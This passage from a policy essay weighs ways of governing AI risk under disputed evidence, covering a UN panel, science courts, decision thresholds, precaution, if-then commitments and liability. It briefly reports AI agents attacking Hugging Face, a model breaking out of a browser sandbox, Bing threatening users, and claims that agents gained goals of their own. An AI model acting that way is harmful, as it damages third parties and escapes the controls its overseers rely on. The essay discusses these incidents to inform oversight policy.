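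Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar complaint about the July report. The report defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who build them. The 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had included "human-defined objectives". But Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the OECD had dropped those words by 2023, so the panel followed an existing trend. The report also says that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment, in a passage Salvaggio quotes with approval. He is right that laws often copy definitions, and the panel could easily add developers to this one. He also argues that warnings about extinction work as free advertising for AI companies, but even if they do, that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

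### Who pays and who takes part

Days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. He reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties are a good reason to check a panel's work, but they don't show that a finding is wrong. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because an investor in OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted the September brief, while a donor who funds research on AI catastrophe might welcome it.

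Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a broader criticism of research on existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field had grown up around a small and rather uniform group, and that a few wealthy donors and a shared philosophy influenced which dangers it studied. They said some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding. They wanted a wider range of researchers in the field and more public say in which risks to take.

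The UN panel is very different from that group, at least in nationality. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two. According to Ressa, they include physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher as well as computer scientists. But one of the two chairs, Yoshua Bengio, has taken a public position on a central question. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls for companies to stop developing ever more capable AI. He has kept the panel away from policy, and told reporters in July that recommendations would make its work very political. Even so, a sceptical government could reasonably ask whether someone with his opinions should lead both of the main international assessments.

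Whether wider membership improves a judgement depends on the question. In the extinction tournament, members of the public predicted short-range events much less accurately than experts or superforecasters, so asking them for probabilities would probably not help. But as Kent argued about particle colliders, scientists have no special authority to decide for everyone else how much risk is acceptable.

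### The science court

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution that would make disagreement useful instead of trying to remove it. A presidential advisory group that he led worked out the details of this "science court" in 1976. It would decide only questions of fact, such as whether a chemical causes cancer at a given dose, and leave elected politicians to decide what to do about it. The procedure had several steps:

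1. Each side in a dispute appoints an advocate, who writes down the factual claims that side considers important.
2. The opposing advocate accepts or challenges each claim, and a mediator tries to narrow the differences.
3. The advocates argue about the remaining claims before a panel of judges and cross-examine each other. The judges are able scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome.
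4. The judges publish what they consider established and what they consider still unknown.

In a court, unlike an ordinary panel, the people who argue are not the people who judge. A court also doesn't require either side to change its mind. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, sceptics and worried specialists talked for eight weeks and hardly changed their views, but a court could still have reported which of their factual claims stood up to questioning.

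No government ever adopted the idea of a science court. Critics, including the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, objected that most of these disputes are about values, and that facts and values are hard to separate. Others feared that a courtroom would exaggerate disagreements, or that the public would treat a provisional verdict as final. In 1977, the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to settle a fight over a high-voltage power line, but opponents of the line did not want to limit the case to scientific facts, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

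The quarrel over the UN brief shows both the appeal and the difficulty of a science court. Judges could hear evidence on whether the agents would have behaved the same way under stricter rules. Cross-examination would also suit a subject where companies hold most of the facts, provided the judges could make them hand over documents. But Tucker and colleagues mainly object to the question the panel asked. A court that took up the claim that "training gave the agents goals of their own" would already have accepted the framing they reject. A science court might work better for narrow questions that both sides agree are important, such as whether a mirror bacterium could feed itself in soil.

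### Scientists who appoint themselves

Scientists can also form a group without waiting for a government, as 38 of them did in 2024 to warn about mirror life. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also appointed themselves, and on 10 November 2026 they published new dates in response to a METR report from that month.

Such a group avoids most of an official panel's delays because it needs no resolution, nominations or approved outline. It can choose a question that governments have not thought to ask, and it can give a date, which the UN panel has not done.

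People who volunteer to write about a danger probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do, so the number of authors on a warning is poor evidence of what researchers in the field generally believe. An official panel can at least include members who start out unconvinced, and readers can learn from its rules how the members were chosen. The mirror-life warning is more persuasive than most, because several of its authors had worked towards making mirror cells and had reason to want that research to continue.

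The two forms can work together if the self-appointed group publishes its data and calculations. A standing panel could then ask people who had no part in the work to repeat the calculations and say where they disagree. The UN panel produced its brief less than four weeks after METR's investigation, so this kind of check need not wait for the May 2027 report.

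## What can be decided before the science is settled?

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. If those were the estimates for this loss, a government that believed the superforecasters should decline the precaution, and one that believed the experts should take it. If the loss were 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and both governments should take the precaution.

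| Loss | Expected loss at 0.38% | Expected loss at 3% | Is a precaution costing 1 worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 3 | Only on the experts' estimate |
| 10,000 | 38 | 300 | On both estimates |

The first decision depends entirely on who is right, but a rough judgement is enough for the second. Before anyone starts a long study, an official can find out which kind of decision she faces by working out the threshold and checking whether serious estimates fall on both sides of it.

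The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works, which may be just as uncertain. A precaution that would remove only 1% of the risk is worth taking against a loss of 10,000 only if the risk is above 1%, and at that threshold the two governments disagree again.

### When is it worth waiting for a study?

Suppose again that the loss is 100, and that a government thinks the two estimates equally likely to be right. The average risk is 1.69%, so if it has to choose now, it should pay 1 for the precaution. A study that showed which estimate was right could save it money. The government would still pay 1 if the risk were 3%, but if it were 0.38%, it would decline the precaution and accept an expected loss of 0.38. The average of 1 and 0.38 is 0.69, so the study is worth up to 0.31.

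This assumes that the study finishes in time. If it ends after the last chance to act, the government has to bear the whole expected loss of 1.69. Let q be the chance that this happens. The expected cost of waiting is then

(1 − q) × 0.69 + q × 1.69 = 0.69 + q,

which is less than 1 only if q is below 31%.

When the loss is 10,000, the government should take the precaution whichever estimate is right, so the study is worth nothing. Waiting for it only adds risk, and even a 1% chance of finishing too late would mean a larger expected loss than taking the precaution. A study is also worthless if it can't distinguish between the two estimates, so a government that waits for another exercise like the tournament may lose time and learn little.

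Sometimes the government can take the precaution temporarily while the study runs. Suppose the temporary precaution costs 0.1 and continuing it afterwards costs the other 0.9. The expected total is 0.74, which is better than acting permanently at once, and better than waiting unprotected if q is above 5%. Biologists took a similar approach in 1974 with their moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments.

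### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to using either estimate this way. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or by deriving it from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine both methods to estimate the risk from large asteroids. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events and no such theory, so the forecaster can offer only her own judgement and her record on other questions.

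Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little that record is worth. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. This exaggerates the problem, because people in a tournament answer the same questions, so luck affects their scores in almost the same way. Roughly 80,000 questions would then be enough, or about 800 if every event had a chance below 1%. But only 38 of the extinction tournament's questions had known outcomes by mid-2025, which is still far too few to tell the two forecasters apart, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds in practice.

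Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a risk estimate based on somebody's intuition is not such a reason. A ban on releasing open-weight models, for example, would heavily burden particular companies and researchers. They accept forecasts of nearer and more measurable events, such as AI's effects on jobs. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

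The usual reply is that inaction also implies a probability. A government that declines to spend 1 unit to prevent a loss of 10,000 is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would make things worse if forecasts are so unreliable, and suggested that good policies should also work well if the risk is high. The objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict others must prove their case. That is a reasonable rule for costly and permanent restrictions, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

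Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, also warned against taking AI researchers' probabilities at face value, but concluded that governments should investigate the risk because nobody could rule it out. They asked for all reasonable precautions against dangers with a sufficient "baseline of scientific plausibility". This condition excludes invented dangers, although people may still disagree about what is plausible.

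### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties deal with uncertainty through the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage, but nobody is obliged to act. Governments adopted a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992.

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proving that an activity is safe on whoever wants to go ahead with it, as a group of scientists and campaigners declared at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998. Taken literally, this would prevent almost any new technology, since nobody can prove that something will never do harm.

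The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle also forbids many precautions, because they have risks of their own. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed many of its nuclear power stations early and burned more coal. In 2019, Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated that the additional air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

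People sometimes can't agree which choice is the precaution. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. This might protect people from dangerous warming, but it might also disrupt the climate, and the Earth could warm suddenly if the spraying stopped. A rule against any activity that might be catastrophic doesn't help when both spraying and continued warming might be catastrophic. The weak form of the precautionary principle avoids this problem, but officials still have to compare the risks on each side.

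### Choices that hold up in many futures

Robust decision-making is a way to compare options without first agreeing on how likely each future is. Analysts list many possible futures, work out how every option would do in each, and look for the conditions in which the best option fails. They then try to improve that option and agree on signs that would make them change course.

In a simple version, the analysts look for the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost in the same future. Suppose AI will turn out to be either safe or dangerous, and dangerous AI would cause a loss of 100. Preparing costs 2 and halves the loss, while a ban costs 30 and prevents it.

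| Option | Cost if AI is safe | Cost if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Prepare | 2 | 52 | 22 |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Preparing has the smallest worst-case regret. It also has the lowest expected loss if the chance of danger is between 4% and 56%, so people with very different forecasts could agree on it.

But if the loss is 10,000, preparing still leaves a loss of 5,002 in the dangerous future, and the ban has by far the smallest worst-case regret. The ban would win however unlikely that future was, as long as the analysts had included it. So they still have to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and when the risk is extinction, that judgment may decide the result.

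Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments mostly prepare for the dangers they consider most likely, which can leave them badly unprepared. The British government kept an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for the way COVID-19 spread through people without symptoms. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about one in 20,000 a year if spread evenly. That is likely enough to be included, but the assessment would still leave the risk out because it is more than two years away.

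In a pilot study, researchers rated the abilities a government would need in a range of AI emergencies. Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. Stopping AI systems already in use ranked highest when they counted only measures that could decide the outcome. The researchers made the ratings themselves and rated each ability at most twice, so the ranking is only illustrative. But it suggests that some preparations are worth making before anyone agrees on the odds.

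### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or warning sign appears. People who expect a danger in 2027 and people who expect it in 2060 can both accept such a promise, because it sets no date. In the timing condition, the promise shortens A, because the response is ready before it is needed.

A useful commitment specifies a capability, a test for it, the safeguards that follow, and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has all four. This is how it applied to cyberattacks in 2026:

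| Part | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Capability | The AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Test | Automated benchmarks, and trials by security experts |
| Safeguards | Tighter security during development, and enough protection before release to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
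| Who decides | OpenAI, which may consult an internal advisory group, with oversight by a committee of its foundation's board |

OpenAI first used this level for a model called Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model whenever it acted on its own. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks, partly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

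Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of them may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, and used two flaws nobody had known about. Experts also found that it could break out of a well-protected web browser and take control of the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

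OpenAI had therefore acted 25 days before it was sure, which is the purpose of an if-then commitment. If the tests had cleared Astra, the company would have lost some weeks of work. OpenAI estimates that one of its precautions, monitoring, adds about 20% to the computing it covers.

But the commitment did not prevent the July attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack involved an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated Sol as "High", one level below Critical. Because OpenAI had not isolated the agents well enough, they did real damage without reaching the highest threshold. Thresholds based on capability alone can miss this kind of danger, and OpenAI has since said it needs a broader approach.

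### Who has to prove what, and to whom?

People who want to stop a project usually have to show that it is dangerous. OpenAI accepted the opposite burden when it treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule out that Astra was. Its monitoring staff are similarly expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

This is a reasonable way to treat a capability that tests have made likely, especially if the precaution is temporary. But "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. Failing a test never proves that a model lacks an ability, since someone may find a better way to use the model. Depending on how cautious it is, a company could therefore rule out a capability after a few tests or never rule it out. OpenAI could make the rule clearer by stating a probability, for example that it will act if the chance that a model has the capability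 is above 5%.

The burden of proof also applied only to Astra's capability. OpenAI wrote the standard for its safeguards and decided for itself that they were good enough for release. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of protection for the requests that get through, and it had promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already objected that the policy does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so commits it to little.

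Companies can also change their commitments. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could argue that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful company. But if every company reasons this way, all of them may continue past a point where each would have preferred to stop.

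Companies continued to pause voluntarily after this change. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies now want common rules, partly because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors don't take the same precautions.

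California law already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy this law and a European code of practice. A company can now be fined for breaking its commitments, but it still largely decides what they are.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the legislation would let the government block unsafe models and place independent evaluators inside companies. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. An investigation as long as METR's recent one of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks, would fit into 90 days but not 60. Critics in Congress want a complete ban on AI that exceeds human abilities.

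OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. According to the summary in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. The first level would depend on whether they can reliably monitor the model. The company suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, that the figures are hard to compare with other companies', and that the proposal leaves enforcement open. The proposal would therefore make the capability levels that trigger safeguards more uniform, but it does not yet establish who checks whether a model has reached them.

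### Rules that produce evidence

Governments disagree about how much evidence they need before they regulate. In 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting measures that are hard to reverse. This standard would protect people from expensive rules against imaginary dangers.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence before making policy can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A good safety record may be misleading when disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions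 before it exploded in 1986.

They add that tobacco companies and their allies called for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 authors had business interests in AI that their article did not disclose. Both are reasons to examine the argument closely, but neither refutes it. The tobacco industry was wrong because there was already strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas the evidence for many risks of advanced AI is weak.

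Casper and colleagues make a more useful distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutritional labels is a process rule. Process rules produce evidence, so thin evidence is a reason to adopt them, even though it may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, paying for independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

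They call the burden of registering too many models practically negligible. That is probably true of a short form, but it is less true of an independent assessment, which needs scarce experts. Process rules shorten J but do not prevent harm directly, so they are not enough if the danger is close. They are still a good choice for a government facing the first decision in this section, where the right choice depends on which estimate is correct. Bommasani and several of his co-authors now support similar measures, including more public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers, so the two sides disagree mainly about restrictions.

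### Liability

Tucker and colleagues recommend making developers pay for the harm they cause. This doesn't need a forecast that everyone accepts, because each developer makes its own and loses money if that forecast is too optimistic. A company that believes its system is safe can go ahead, and a less confident one will spend more on safeguards. If the law requires insurance, insurers also have a reason to inspect the company.

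Liability works best if courts can find out what the company knew. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California case about a car whose fuel tank caught fire in a collision, internal documents helped the victims win. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers therefore advise companies not to write down dangers, which deprives regulators and scientists of evidence they need. Casper and colleagues propose requiring companies to document risks and letting courts compare one developer's precautions with another's. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, including the European Union, China and the United States, had given courts this power.

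The main weakness of liability is that some losses are too large for a company to cover, which gives it less reason to be careful. A company worth $1 trillion that might cause $100 trillion of damage stands to lose only 1% of what it puts at risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an accident did $1 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the company would owe another $100 million. This would give it a reason to prevent disasters for which nobody could collect damages. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and the experts who testify would disagree about that as they do about other forecasts.
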